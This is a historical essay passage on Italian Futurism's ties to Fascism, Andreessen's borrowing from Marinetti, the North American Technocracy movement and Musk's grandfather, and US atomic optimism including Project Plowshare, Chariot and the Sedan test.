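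By then Mussolini had kept the king and was courting the Church, so both of Marinetti's reasons for leaving still applied, but Marinetti gave way. In 1929 he accepted a seat in Mussolini's new Royal Academy of Italy, though he had called academies cemeteries twenty years earlier. In 1931 he launched a Futurist sacred art. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, he recruited for the war and, at 58, sought Mussolini's permission to fight in it. Marinetti had called war hygienic, but the Ethiopian soldiers and civilians on whom Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas had no say in it. He volunteered again in 1942, aged 65, for the Russian front, according to MA-g's *Filippo Tommaso Marinetti*, and died in December 1944, still loyal to Mussolini.

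Mussolini gained more from the alliance than the Futurists did. When his movement was small, Marinetti brought it a famous name, a newspaper, contacts among the Arditi and experience of staging political events in theatres and squares. Later the Futurists painted portraits of Mussolini, and Marinetti spoke for the regime abroad.

In return Marinetti received honours, and his artists appeared at official events. He most wanted Futurism to become the official art of the state, but Mussolini never gave any style that position. The Futurists did not get a republic or the removal of the Pope either, and Italian women could not vote in a national election until after the Second World War. The chapter on the 1930s in Ialongo's *Filippo Tommaso Marinetti* (2015) is titled "Isolation and impotence".

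### How close were the two movements?

MacNett's *The Fascist-Futurist Challenge to Liberal Modernity* sorts historians into three camps. Some think others have exaggerated the link between Futurism and Fascism. Rosalind McKever treats the Futurists mainly as artists, and Ulrich Schmid stresses that Mussolini never adopted their art as policy. MacNett replies that the Futurists issued political manifestos for more than thirty years, and that official favour is not the only sign of an alliance.

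Anne Bowler and Valerio Ferme accept that the link between Futurism and Fascism was real but think it was limited. In their view, the Futurists lost much of their faith once Mussolini made peace with the Church, the monarchy and the Roman past. In 1923 the critic Giuseppe Prezzolini argued that the two movements were incompatible, because Fascists wanted tradition, obedience and compulsory Latin, which Futurists had promised to get rid of.

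Ialongo argues that Marinetti and his movement grew closer to Fascism over time. He points out that Futurists took up "aeropainting", paintings of flight, in 1929 as Italy was building up its air force, and that they turned to religious art after Mussolini reached an agreement with the Church.

Prezzolini was right about the ideas, but Ialongo gives the better account of Marinetti, who dropped the ideas that got in the way of an alliance with Fascism. That account fits the movement as a whole less well, because many members left. The evidence supports Sweat's view that nationalism was the weak point. Marinetti had already ranked Italy above freedom in 1913, so he had little ground for resisting a dictator who promised to make Italy great.

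### The Russian Futurists

A love of machines was not enough to make Futurists fascists, as the movement in Russia shows. BODY's *Death of the Artists* (2021) recounts that Marinetti toured Russia in January 1914 hoping the Futurists there would accept him as their leader, and that many refused. After the 1917 revolution, the most famous Russian Futurist, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky, sided with the Bolsheviks and made propaganda posters for them.

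The comparison is imperfect because some Russian Futurists, such as the poet Velimir Khlebnikov, cared more about ancient Slavic words than about motor cars. But Mayakovsky celebrated modern technology and ended up on the opposite political side from Marinetti, so worshipping machines does not necessarily lead to fascism. The Italians' nationalism and belief that war improves a people led far more directly to Mussolini.

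Still, in both countries, artists who wanted to wipe out the past attached themselves to a revolutionary party that became a dictatorship. Contempt for existing institutions may have made that easier, as it had for the Saint-Simonians under Napoleon III, but two countries in the aftermath of the same war are too few to prove it.

### What Andreessen took from Marinetti

Marinetti's seventh point, about literature, is that beauty exists only in struggle, that every masterpiece is aggressive, and that poetry must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown" to make them bow before man. Andreessen (2023) reused the passage in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* points out that he copied the first two sentences and replaced "poetry" with "technology" in the third.

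Andreessen deliberately borrowed from Marinetti's manifesto. He wrote that he was paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place" and did not name it there, but he listed Marinetti among his "patron saints" at the end. His wording also exactly matches one English version of the manifesto, while the translation in Marinetti's *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism* has "a violent attack on unknown forces".

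Changing one word alters the meaning a good deal, because an aggressive technology may injure people and an aggressive poem does not. But the target in both versions is the unknown, and Andreessen says elsewhere that people can channel their drive to gain territory into building things. Saint-Simon had similarly hoped to turn the urge to dominate away from people and towards nature.

Readers disagree about how much the passage matters. The Free Market Futurist, a sympathetic newsletter, calls it a "very oblique reference to the crazy Italian Futurists" and finds more of the novelist Ayn Rand in the text. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) rejects Andreessen's claim to stand outside politics. The harshest reading is that anyone who honours Marinetti is flirting with fascism. Artefacts of Writing printed a version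 of this reading, produced by ChatGPT on request, with a warning of a "technofascist temptation".

That reading has some support. Andreessen honoured Marinetti, who co-wrote a Fascist programme and served Mussolini for two decades, without mentioning either fact. He also shares Marinetti's taste for conquest and habit of naming enemies. But one of the enemies he names is authoritarianism. He calls technology universal, open to people of any nation or race, and praises markets for occupying men who would otherwise raise armies, whereas Marinetti wanted armies raised. The passage is therefore good evidence that Andreessen admires the Futurists' aggression, but not that he shares their politics.

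The two men are closer on risk. Andreessen lists "risk" and "leaps into the unknown" among his values, next to courage and ambition, which sounds like Marinetti's love of danger. But his argument for fast development is mostly more conventional: he expects it to save lives and make everyone richer. Someone who argues that way can change his mind if the harm turns out to outweigh the benefit.

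## The Technocracy movement in North America, 1919 to the 1940s

The Technocrats of North America wanted technicians to govern from the start, without elections, whereas Marinetti's party wanted twenty elected technicians to govern Italy only if its new parliament failed. The Technocrats promised every adult a large and equal income for about sixteen hours of work a week. In the winter of 1932–33, when at least a quarter of American workers had no job, many newspapers took their proposal seriously as an answer to the Depression.

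### Veblen and the Technical Alliance

The economist Thorstein Veblen supplied much of the movement's argument. In essays from 1919, collected in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he distinguished industry, which makes goods, from business, which makes money. He argued that engineers already ran the factories and railways, while their employers limited output to the most profitable level. If the engineers went on strike together, he wrote, they could stop the economy within weeks, and a "soviet of technicians" could take it over. The soviet would cancel "absentee ownership", meaning the ownership of useful things by people who do not work with them, and keep businessmen out of every responsible post.

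Veblen did not expect any of this to happen soon. He called the engineers "fairly contented subalterns" and thought most Americans trusted businessmen and regarded technicians as cranks. He also warned that a strike without the support of skilled workers and the consent of the public would bring only a period of hardship.

In 1919 Veblen joined the Technical Alliance, a small New York group led by Howard Scott, a self-described engineer. Other members included Charles Steinmetz, an electrical engineer at General Electric, and the physicist Richard Tolman. The group did paid research for railway unions and for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. It also began surveying energy use in North American industry, but broke up in 1921 before finishing. In *History and Purpose of Technocracy*, Scott (1965) denied that Veblen had influenced him. That is hard to believe, because by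 his own account he and Veblen organised seminars together in 1919, and both men blamed the price system for idle factories.

### Scott, Hubbert and Columbia

Scott spent the 1920s talking about energy in the cafés and studios of Greenwich Village. At the end of 1932, Time magazine reported that he had worked in a cement-pouring gang in Alabama and later delivered floor polish for his own small company. Members of the Technical Alliance had wrongly believed he held a German doctorate.

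Two men with better credentials helped Scott return. One was M. King Hubbert, a young geophysicist who had joined Columbia University in 1930 and later became famous for forecasting the peak of American oil production. The other was Walter Rautenstrauch, Columbia's professor of industrial engineering, who gave Scott a room there. About three dozen unemployed engineers, architects and draughtsmen resumed the energy survey. According to McCabe (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of the Hubbert Curve*, Hubbert later wrote the movement's textbook, the *Technocracy Study Course*, although it does not credit him.

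### Why abundance would break the price system

Lesson 21 of the textbook, reproduced in the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), argues that machines let factories make more goods with fewer hours of work. Because employers pay people by the hour, workers then earn too little to buy everything the factories could produce, so firms cut production. According to the lesson, a handful of companies now make most of each product, so they tend to cut production together and the whole economy stalls.

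The energy survey was meant to support this with figures. According to Time, the Technocrats cited a machine that made 442 light bulbs a minute and replaced 10,000 men. They concluded that prices could work only while goods were scarce. In *The Energy Certificate*, Fezer (1938) compared the coming abundance to air, which nobody buys or sells because there is plenty for everyone. The comparison is weak because air doesn't have to be manufactured, and no one has to decide how much of it to make. In *The Last Utopians*, Argyle (2018) adds that Scott underestimated how many new jobs technology would create.

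Hubbert's textbook is an unusually pure example of technological determinism. It describes the move to a planned, automatic economy as unstoppable, and people's preference for any other goal as "irrelevant".

### How an energy certificate would work

Making anything takes energy, so the Technocrats proposed to abolish money and measure goods and services by the energy needed to produce them. A governing board would first decide how much energy the continent could use over two years. It would subtract the amount needed for roads, schools, hospitals and new factories, and divide the rest equally among all adult men and women. The textbook gives the example of an income of 100,000 kilocalories a day, or 73 million over the two years. It also gives the energy needed to drive a Ford 15 miles as about a gallon of petrol. A gallon holds roughly 30,000 kilocalories, so a day's income would cover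 about 50 miles of driving.

Fezer described a single purchase. A man who works at a blast furnace in Cleveland has 13,090 units left and picks out a pair of size 11 shoes that took 23 units to make. He signs a certificate, which resembles a blank cheque, and a machine prints the 23 units on it and carries the remaining 13,067 over to his next certificate. The purchase cancels the 23 units, so the shop does not keep them. A central office records the sale and uses such records to decide how many shoes to make.

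People could not lend, sell or give away their certificates, which would expire at the end of the period, so nobody could save enough to buy a factory or live on interest. Fezer also noted that officials could, if necessary, trace a person's movements across the continent by their purchases.

The system works fairly well for shoes, because a factory can make another pair, but less well for things that are scarce for reasons other than energy. Suppose a house by the sea and a house beside a blast furnace take the same energy to build. They would cost the same, but far more people would want the house by the sea than could live in it. Someone would have to choose who got it by a queue, a lottery or an official's decision, and the energy figure would not help. In 1964 the economist J. Kaye Faulkner told Scott that economists' main criticism was that his system had no theory of value or demand.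 Scott replied that people's cultural values had "little use" in designing a system that could be controlled.

The certificates also gave citizens no say in how the board initially divided energy among different uses. A person who wanted more hospitals and fewer cars could choose not to travel by car, but only the board could redirect the energy saved to hospitals. Fezer nevertheless presented citizens' spending as a continuous mandate to the administration, which would make elected representatives unnecessary.

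### The Technate

The Technocrats called their future state the Technate. It would cover North America from Panama to the Arctic and divide all work into about ninety "Functional Sequences", such as transport, steel and public health. Superiors would appoint their subordinates. The heads of the sequences would sit with a few other directors on a board of about a hundred, the Continental Control, which would choose a Continental Director from its own members. He would serve until retirement unless two-thirds of the board removed him. There would be no elections or juries, and the police would come under the discipline of the armed forces.

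The textbook's model was the Bell telephone system, where 300,000 people kept the lines working and nobody elected the engineers. A badly designed circuit fails no matter who ordered it, so mistakes show up quickly. The example assumes that everyone agrees on the goal, as telephone users do. People who disagree about whether to build a dam or pay for more nurses cannot settle it by testing which one works. The textbook's one safeguard was that each director would have to carry out the board's decisions in his own field, and so would think twice about foolish ones. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* asks why engineers with complete power would be any less self-interested than other people.

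The sociologist Daniel Bell regarded Saint-Simon as the first technocrat, and the Technate's ranking by ability resembles his. Others considered the Technate socialist. Temple (1944), writing as a socialist, called this a myth and denied that the Technocrats had contributed anything new. Scott also denied that the Technate was socialist, saying Marxism was too bourgeois for North America.

### The craze and the Hotel Pierre

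The *New York Times* first reported on the Columbia group in June 1932. Between that November and the following March, it published more than a hundred stories about Technocracy, according to Lepore's *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk* (2025). Time's *Technocracy's Week* reports that a Californian shop held a "Pre-Technocracy Clearance Sale" and that a Chicago policeman arrested two men as "Reds" because he heard them arguing about Technocracy. The American Engineering Council, however, called it the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated". Scott's staff had promised 3,000 charts of industrial energy use but had about fifty ready to show.

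On 13 January 1933 Scott spoke on national radio from the Hotel Pierre in New York, before 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists. He warned that conditions would get worse and refused to answer questions. Within days, members of Congress were mocking him and Columbia was distancing itself from him. Some followers later claimed that someone had drugged him. The Columbia group split the same month. The writer Harold Loeb led one faction, which collapsed in 1936, and Scott led the other, Technocracy Incorporated.

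Scott's organisation survived by becoming something like a fraternal lodge. Members wore grey suits, drove grey cars and saluted him. Argyle describes a Technocratic wedding in Winnipeg with a guard of honour in grey, and a Technocracy orchestra in Vancouver. As late as 1947, a convoy of 600 cars drove to British Columbia, and 5,000 people paid a dollar each to hear Scott speak.

Nobody knows how many members the movement had. American Heritage estimates that clubs across the United States "may have numbered" up to 250,000 people in early 1933. Lepore gives a higher figure for a single branch at its height, and The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* puts the movement's membership in the hundreds of thousands in the late 1930s. These figures cover different groups at different dates, and many clubs had no connection with Scott. When Faulkner asked Scott for membership numbers in March 1964,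 Scott sent a long reply without any, and Faulkner had to ask again. These totals are weaker evidence of a national following than the crowds at Scott's meetings are of a following in the thousands in western Canada.

### The Canadian ban

In June 1940 the Canadian government banned Technocracy Incorporated, along with the Communist Party, the Jehovah's Witnesses and other groups. Prime Minister Mackenzie King told Parliament that Technocracy Incorporated aimed to overthrow the government by force. Police padlocked its offices and took records and furniture. Scott always maintained that the movement had never considered force, but Faulkner found a report quoting him in 1933 as ready to use "force and bayonets".

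According to Argyle, the authorities presented no evidence that the group had advocated violence, and they lifted the ban without explanation in October 1943. Scott thought his proposal to conscript the continent's wealth as well as its men had provoked the ban. The Technocrats never governed, so the movement's burdens fell mostly on ordinary members. One Winnipeg director had sold his grocery shop to work for the movement full time.

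### Why it failed

The movement attracted few of the engineers and technical experts it wanted to put in charge. *Technocracy's Week* repeats a report that about 2,000 engineers and scientists had secretly enlisted, out of the 300,000 engineers and technical experts in the country. According to *The Brooklyn Rail*, Scott's later organisation appealed more to artists and writers than to engineers. Veblen had foreseen this lack of support, arguing that well-paid engineers had little reason to fight their employers.

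It also had no means of taking power. Scott barred officers and members of political parties from joining, ran no candidates and organised no strikes. He insisted that Technocracy had no "theory of assumption of political power" because it expected the price system to collapse by itself. Members could do little except study and wait for the collapse, which the Technocrats predicted for 1937 and then for some time before 1940. In October 1939 Scott told an audience in Winnipeg that it would come within four years.

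Lepore attributes Technocracy's failure chiefly to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. It offered jobs and relief without abolishing elections, and Townley adds that the unions supported it almost unanimously. It also hired many of Scott's former associates. Leland Olds went to the federal power agency, Leon Henderson ran price controls, and even Loeb worked on a federal survey of what American industry could produce. Scott complained that Roosevelt had hired them to make his programme look visionary. But the dates support only part of Lepore's explanation. Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, seven weeks after the speech at the Hotel Pierre had exposed Scott to ridicule. The New Deal better explains why Technocracy never regained a national audience than why it collapsed in January, which was largely Scott's own doing.

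### Joshua Haldeman and Elon Musk

Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor in Regina who had lost his farm in the Depression, was active in Technocracy Incorporated from 1936 to 1941. His daughter Maye is Elon Musk's mother. *Doctor Strange* (Lepore and Lorinc, 2025) calls him the movement's leader in Canada, but in other accounts he led only its Regina branch. Police arrested him in Vancouver in October 1940. Argyle writes that a court acquitted him of belonging to an illegal organisation. Lepore reports a conviction, and the biographical article *Joshua N. Haldeman* records a $200 fine over a statement he had published, so the accounts may describe different charges.

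Haldeman then moved on to the Social Credit Party and stood for it in the 1945 federal election, coming fourth, according to paNOW's *Maverick politics and technological pursuits* (2025). He emigrated to South Africa in 1950. His family connection to Elon Musk has since led to some false claims. Duke (2025), in *Photo Does NOT Show Elon Musk's Grandfather Joshua Haldeman At Technocracy Office*, found that a widely shared picture said to show Haldeman actually shows Howard Scott.

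Lepore, a historian at Harvard, makes the fullest case that Musk inherited his grandfather's ideas. In 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which cut federal agencies and staff for President Donald Trump. Lepore argues that the Technocracy manuals of the early 1930s contained much of what DOGE attempted. The Technocrats wanted to replace officials with engineers, merge overlapping agencies and abolish nine-tenths of the courts. Musk's team hoped to replace civil servants with AI models. Haldeman called for a "watchdog financial agency" to fight waste and warned of "mass mind conditioning", much as Musk attacks a "woke mind virus". He also wanted to get rid of banks, which Musk's company X.com set out to transform. Lepore adds that the family still remembered Haldeman vividly when Musk stayed with relatives in Saskatchewan in 1989.

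This shows that Musk is descended from a Technocrat, but not that Technocracy influenced him. Haldeman died in 1974, when Musk was two. Lepore quotes no statement in which Musk credits his grandfather or the manuals with his ideas about government. Two of her closest parallels, the watchdog agency and the mind conditioning, come from Haldeman's years in South Africa, after he had left Technocracy. They may show what Musk could have picked up from family talk, but they are poor evidence that the movement survived.

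The two programmes also had opposing main aims. The Technocrats wanted to abolish money, private ownership of industry and unequal incomes, and to have one organisation run every job on the continent, while DOGE tried to make the state smaller. Townley notes that Musk's businesses depend on private enterprise. The Brooklyn Rail traces the technocratic idea to Silicon Valley through the investor Peter Thiel, but concedes that the idea's present admirers want to save capitalism. These admirers do share the older movement's belief that technical ability entitles a person to overrule elected politicians and civil servants. Musk could act on that belief because he was rich enough to help elect a president. He could not have built up such wealth in a Technate, where income could not be saved from one two-year period to the next.

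## Atomic optimism in the United States, 1945 to the 1970s

The Technocrats wanted to ration energy equally, but after 1945 some Americans expected energy to be so abundant that nobody would need to keep track of how much they used. Unlike the Technocrats, these enthusiasts had a place inside the government. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body that controlled the reactors, the bombs and most of what anyone could publish about either. The enthusiasts had no formal membership or uniform, but they gathered around the AEC and its weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, where the physicist Edward Teller hoped to use hydrogen bombs to dig harbours and canals.

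### "Too cheap to meter"

Early enthusiasts promised small reactors that would heat houses and power cars and locomotives. According to Power Magazine, none of these existed when Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953. Nevertheless, in September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to famine, and much longer lives once scientists understood ageing.

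The phrase later embarrassed the nuclear industry, and some of its defenders argued that Strauss had meant fusion, which joins light atoms. He almost certainly meant fission, which splits heavy atoms such as uranium and is the process used in commercial reactors. Strauss did support a secret fusion programme, but *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds no evidence in his papers that he had fusion in mind. A few days after the speech, reporters asked him about power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction and said the day might be close. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called its prospects very long-range.

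He also told the science writers that he was speaking for himself. The experts expected much less. *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) quotes a 1954 congressional report on the AEC's reactor plans that gave the pressurised water reactor "a poor long-term prospect for producing low-cost atomic power". That design became the most common in the country. In the early 1960s, most people in government and industry still thought nuclear power would not compete with fossil fuels until the 1970s, according to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*.

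Electricity companies disliked the slogan because fuel makes up only a small part of a customer's bill. Customers also pay for the power station, the wires and the staff, so even free uranium would not make electricity free. The president of a Cleveland utility called the idea "a myth".

In June 1956 Strauss himself opposed proposals in Congress for a large crash building programme financed by the government, and denied that the country was in a "kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union, the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* reported at the time. Private companies still needed help. The AEC paid most of the bill for the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957 with a modified naval reactor, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*.

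### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that an international agency collect uranium and distribute it for peaceful uses. Congress changed the law the next year so that the United States could share reactor technology with countries that promised not to build bombs. Under the programme, called Atoms for Peace, the government then trained foreign scientists, declassified research and supplied reactors and fuel.

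Eisenhower sincerely feared the arms race, and worried that as atomic bombs became cheaper, generals would come to treat them as ordinary weapons. But his Atoms for Peace programme also had a diplomatic purpose. It reassured European allies and let the United States appear generous before the Soviet Union could make a similar offer. It was also useful militarily because it drew attention to peaceful uses of atomic energy while the country went on building more powerful bombs. Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) calls the programme partly a propaganda manoeuvre, but says the government backed it with real help.

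Some of that help went into weapons. India became the first country to receive nuclear material under the programme, in 1955, and Americans trained some of its nuclear scientists. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and Pakistan then committed itself to building its own bomb. Atoms for Peace also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which still inspects nuclear sites, and prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Strict secrecy might not have worked any better, since it had not stopped the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949.

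### Project Plowshare

Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 prompted physicists at Livermore to consider another route. They calculated that 520 nuclear explosions could cut a 160-mile canal through Israel's Negev desert. Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024) describes this as more a thought experiment than a plan. But in February 1957 the laboratory held a secret conference on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, and that summer the AEC set up Project Plowshare, named after the biblical promise to beat swords into ploughshares.

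The economic case depended on the low price of very large bombs relative to the energy they released. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* reports that in 1964 the AEC projected charging industry $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosive and $600,000 for a two-megaton one. The bigger bomb released 200 times as much energy for less than twice the price, so a kiloton cost $300 instead of $35,000. Nuclear digging could therefore cost less than using bulldozers only on an enormous scale. Gary Higgins, a division leader at Livermore, wrote in 1970 that it made sense only with explosions of at least about 100 kilotons.

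An explosion that digs a hole has to break the surface, and some of its radioactivity escapes with the dust. Teller proposed a "clean" bomb that would get most of its energy from fusion, which leaves much less radioactive debris than fission. Because every hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off, he could reduce the fallout but not eliminate it.

Plowshare also served the weapons programme. In 1958 Strauss said it should create a climate of opinion "more favorable to weapons development and tests", according to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 7*. Teller opposed the test ban that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were then discussing, and peaceful explosions gave Livermore a reason to continue testing. He also warned that the Soviet Union would win allies by offering them gigantic nuclear projects, much as some AI developers now warn about losing a race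 with China. Power Magazine is scathing about the programme but accepts that Teller wanted to help humanity.

### Project Chariot

In July 1958 Teller arrived unannounced in Juneau, Alaska's capital, and promised the territory a harbour. Livermore planned to blast it out of the coast at Cape Thompson, in the far north-west. Teller said his engineers could dig it in the shape of a polar bear if anyone wanted. An early design called for nuclear explosions totalling 2.4 megatons, about 160 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. By November 1960 Livermore had cut this to 280 kilotons.

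Hardly anyone had a use for the harbour, because the sea there was frozen for about nine months of the year and the coal that Teller expected ships to collect lay far inland. In 1959 the AEC's new chairman, John McCone, told Congress that "we couldn't find a customer for the harbor". The remaining purpose was to demonstrate the method before trying to sell it abroad.

The Iñupiat village of Point Hope, about 30 miles away, would have borne much of the fallout. The villagers hunted caribou in the area, which the project's promoters described as a barren wasteland far from where anyone lived. They knew that an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 had contaminated inhabited islands in the Pacific. At a meeting in March 1960, Kitty Kinneeveauk told the AEC's representatives, "I'm pretty sure you don't like to see your homeland blasted". AEC officials, however, wrote that it might be appropriate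 to accept "some additional risk to the health and safety of the public".

The AEC had by then hired biologists from the University of Alaska to study the area, partly to quiet their criticism. The biologists discovered that fallout from tests elsewhere in the world was already reaching the villagers. Lichens absorb fallout very efficiently, caribou eat lichens in winter, and people eat the caribou. Radioactive strontium moves up this food chain and collects in bone. A forecast based only on how much fallout would land on the ground therefore understated the danger to people who lived by hunting.

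In August 1960, while fieldwork was still under way, the AEC's chief environmental analyst, John Wolfe, announced at Point Hope that the studies had found "no biological objections". Several researchers disagreed. According to Power Magazine, the AEC threatened not to renew the contracts of those who would not conform. In March 1961 William Pruitt, Leslie Viereck and Don Foote published their criticisms in the bulletin of a small conservation society in Fairbanks. Barry Commoner, a plant physiologist in St Louis, had his group reprint them for a national audience.

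Point Hope's council wrote to the interior secretary, Stewart Udall, in July 1961, claiming prior rights to the land. Udall's department was responsible for both federal land and Native affairs, and in January 1962 he told the AEC that his department would review any environmental study of the project. The AEC shelved Chariot that August. The villagers and biologists may not have stopped it alone, since there were other pressures, including the test-ban talks and the lack of a customer, but they forced the AEC to defend its claims before a department it didn't control. The AEC later published 42 studies of the region in a 1,200-page volume, which many people regard as the first environmental impact statement.

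In 1962 government scientists ran experiments with radioactive tracers at the site and buried the contaminated soil there. The villagers learned of this only about thirty years later, and the government then had to remove the soil.

### The Sedan test

Chariot was failing, and the AEC wanted a success to announce in its place. On 6 July 1962 Livermore's scientists exploded a 104-kiloton hydrogen bomb, called Sedan, 635 feet under the Nevada desert. A dome of earth rose about 300 feet and burst, leaving a crater 1,280 feet across and 320 feet deep. The U.S. Department of Energy says the explosion moved 7.5 million cubic yards of earth, while Distillations gives a figure of 6.5 million.

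Within an hour, the AEC announced in a press release that 95 per cent of the radioactivity had stayed in the ground or fallen straight back. Nobody could have measured that so quickly. In its final report, in 1965, the AEC admitted that the dust cloud was 50 per cent bigger than predicted and dropped nearly five times as much radioactivity. In Ely, Nevada, more than a hundred miles away, the dust was so thick that the town turned on its streetlights at four in the afternoon. Within five days the cloud had crossed six states and entered Canada.

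The main danger came from iodine-131, which falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroids of people who drink it, especially children. *History of the Nevada Test Site and Nuclear Testing Background* estimates that the Sedan test released 880,000 curies of it. Robert Pendleton, a radiation specialist at the University of Utah, found high levels in local milk and proposed turning the milk into cheese and powder. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than one per cent would have been left after eight weeks in storage. The AEC and the Public Health Service ignored his advice.

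By one common estimate, Sedan exposed more than 13 million people to fallout, more than any other American test. But that figure counts everyone the fallout reached, however small the dose. The National Cancer Institute's *Estimated Thyroid Doses Resulting from Atmospheric Bomb Tests* attributes only 2 per cent of the population's total thyroid dose from the Nevada site to the tests of 1961 to 1970, and nearly all the rest to the weapons tests of the 1950s. Other estimates, of radiation from outside the body, put Sedan's share at just under 7 per cent. Plowshare therefore added to a harm that the military programme had mostly caused already. Sedan's crater was also in soft desert soil, and Higgins conceded in 1970 that engineers could learn little from it about digging through rock, which most of the proposed projects required.

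### What the programme delivered

Funding for nuclear excavation rose after Sedan. In 1964 Congress authorised $17.5 million to study a new sea-level canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific, the kind Lesseps had wanted. One plan for Panama called for about 250 explosions. Pell reports that up to 30,000 people might have had to leave their homes. In 1970 the study commission advised against basing any canal decision on nuclear excavation. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* gives a different reason for dropping the canal, the study's forecast that the existing one would not reach capacity until 1995.

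Plowshare's managers had meanwhile turned to natural gas, hoping that nuclear explosions would crack rock that released it too slowly. After a 29-kiloton explosion in New Mexico in 1967, the well produced six to eight times as much gas as before, but the gas contained radioactive tritium and the gas company could not sell it. A second test, in Colorado in 1969, cost nearly $11 million and yielded gas worth $1.5 million at most. In the third, in 1973, three bombs in one well created separate cavities instead of the single connected one the engineers wanted. The three tests cost about $82 million. Even if customers had accepted the gas, 25 years of sales would have recovered only 15 to 40 per cent of that, according to the Nevada National Security Site.

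Between 1961 and 1973 the programme exploded 35 devices in 27 tests, at a total cost that Power Magazine puts at $770 million in 1996 dollars. The programme produced no harbour, canal or usable gas field. Livermore's own *Summary of U.S. PNE experience* concluded that proving any peaceful use in the United States would take more research. The laboratory did gain a biomedical programme and a centre that forecasts how radioactive releases spread, both originally set up to study fallout. Official funding stopped in June 1975, although some histories date the end to 1977. The Soviet Union went further with a similar programme and made a reservoir with a 140-kiloton explosion, so the Americans had less trouble moving earth than doing it safely, cheaply and with public consent.

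The companies that joined the gas tests lost money, but they had chosen to take part. People in Point Hope and the dairy-farming parts of Utah had not chosen to be involved, and they stood to gain almost nothing. Livermore gained the most because each explosion kept its bomb designers at work.

### A promoter as its own regulator

Congress had instructed the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to ensure its safety. An official NRC history calls this a "statutory conflict of interest". In Alaska, the AEC wanted the harbour, chose the site, paid for the safety studies and announced their findings. In Nevada, it controlled access to the test site and released the first figures. Anyone who doubted those figures had to collect their own, as Pendleton did with the milk.

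The problem came from sincere belief as well as dishonesty. An official who believes that a technology will end famine has a reason to treat doubts about it as obstacles. The AEC had a regulatory staff and an advisory committee on reactor safety to raise such doubts, but the staff answered to the same commissioners who promoted nuclear power. This conflict of interest did not decide every case. For example, the AEC refused to let the company behind the 1969 Colorado test sell its contaminated gas.

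Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and a separate agency took over research and promotion. The NRC later blocked sales of gas from the 1973 test because it contained strontium-90.

### Did caution stop nuclear power?

Accelerationists draw the opposite lesson from this period. The best-known of them, Marc Andreessen, rejects the precautionary principle, the rule that we should not wait for proof before protecting against a serious possible harm. Accelerationists argue that frightened regulators made reactors too expensive, so utilities burned coal instead, and the smoke killed people.

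The evidence on deaths strongly supports part of this. In *The Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, and that from nuclear power about 0.05. Our World in Data, which includes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, puts the overall figures at 24.6 and 0.03. At these rates, a large coal station producing about seven terawatt-hours a year would kill about 170 people a year, and a nuclear station with the same output would kill fewer than one.

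Nuclear reactors need far less fuel than coal plants. Atomic Insights' *Did the Nuclear Renaissance in the U.S. falter*, a piece of pro-nuclear advocacy, says a large nuclear plant uses about seven pounds of fuel a day, compared with 11,000 tons for a coal plant. It also counts only three deaths from nuclear accidents in the United States over forty years, which excludes uranium miners who died of lung cancer.

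In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity, which is reasonable for most of that period. It is harder to estimate how many deaths unbuilt reactors would have prevented, because one must also guess how many reactors utilities would have bought and what those reactors would have cost. Comparing deaths per unit of energy also leaves out the spread of nuclear weapons, and past averages are a poor guide to the risk of an accident worse than any so far.

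It is less clear that regulation made reactors expensive. Between 1963 and 1966, General Electric and Westinghouse sold plants at fixed prices, which made nuclear power look affordable. Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* reports that the quoted cost of building a large plant then rose by 20 per cent between 1967 and early 1969. Nuclear power's share of new generating orders fell from more than half in 1967 to around 15 per cent in the first nine months of 1969. The NRC did not yet exist, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island was ten years away. The AEC, which wanted the industry to grow, was still in charge of safety.

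Regulation probably mattered more later. In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" factors, such as the supervision of labour, caused more than half of the increase in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings, which hold in radioactivity after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that rise. Workers on recent projects were also far less productive than the industry had expected. An accelerationist can fairly reply that changing rules create some of the soft costs, since engineers have to redraw plans while crews wait. The study's categories do not fully separate such delays from bad management.

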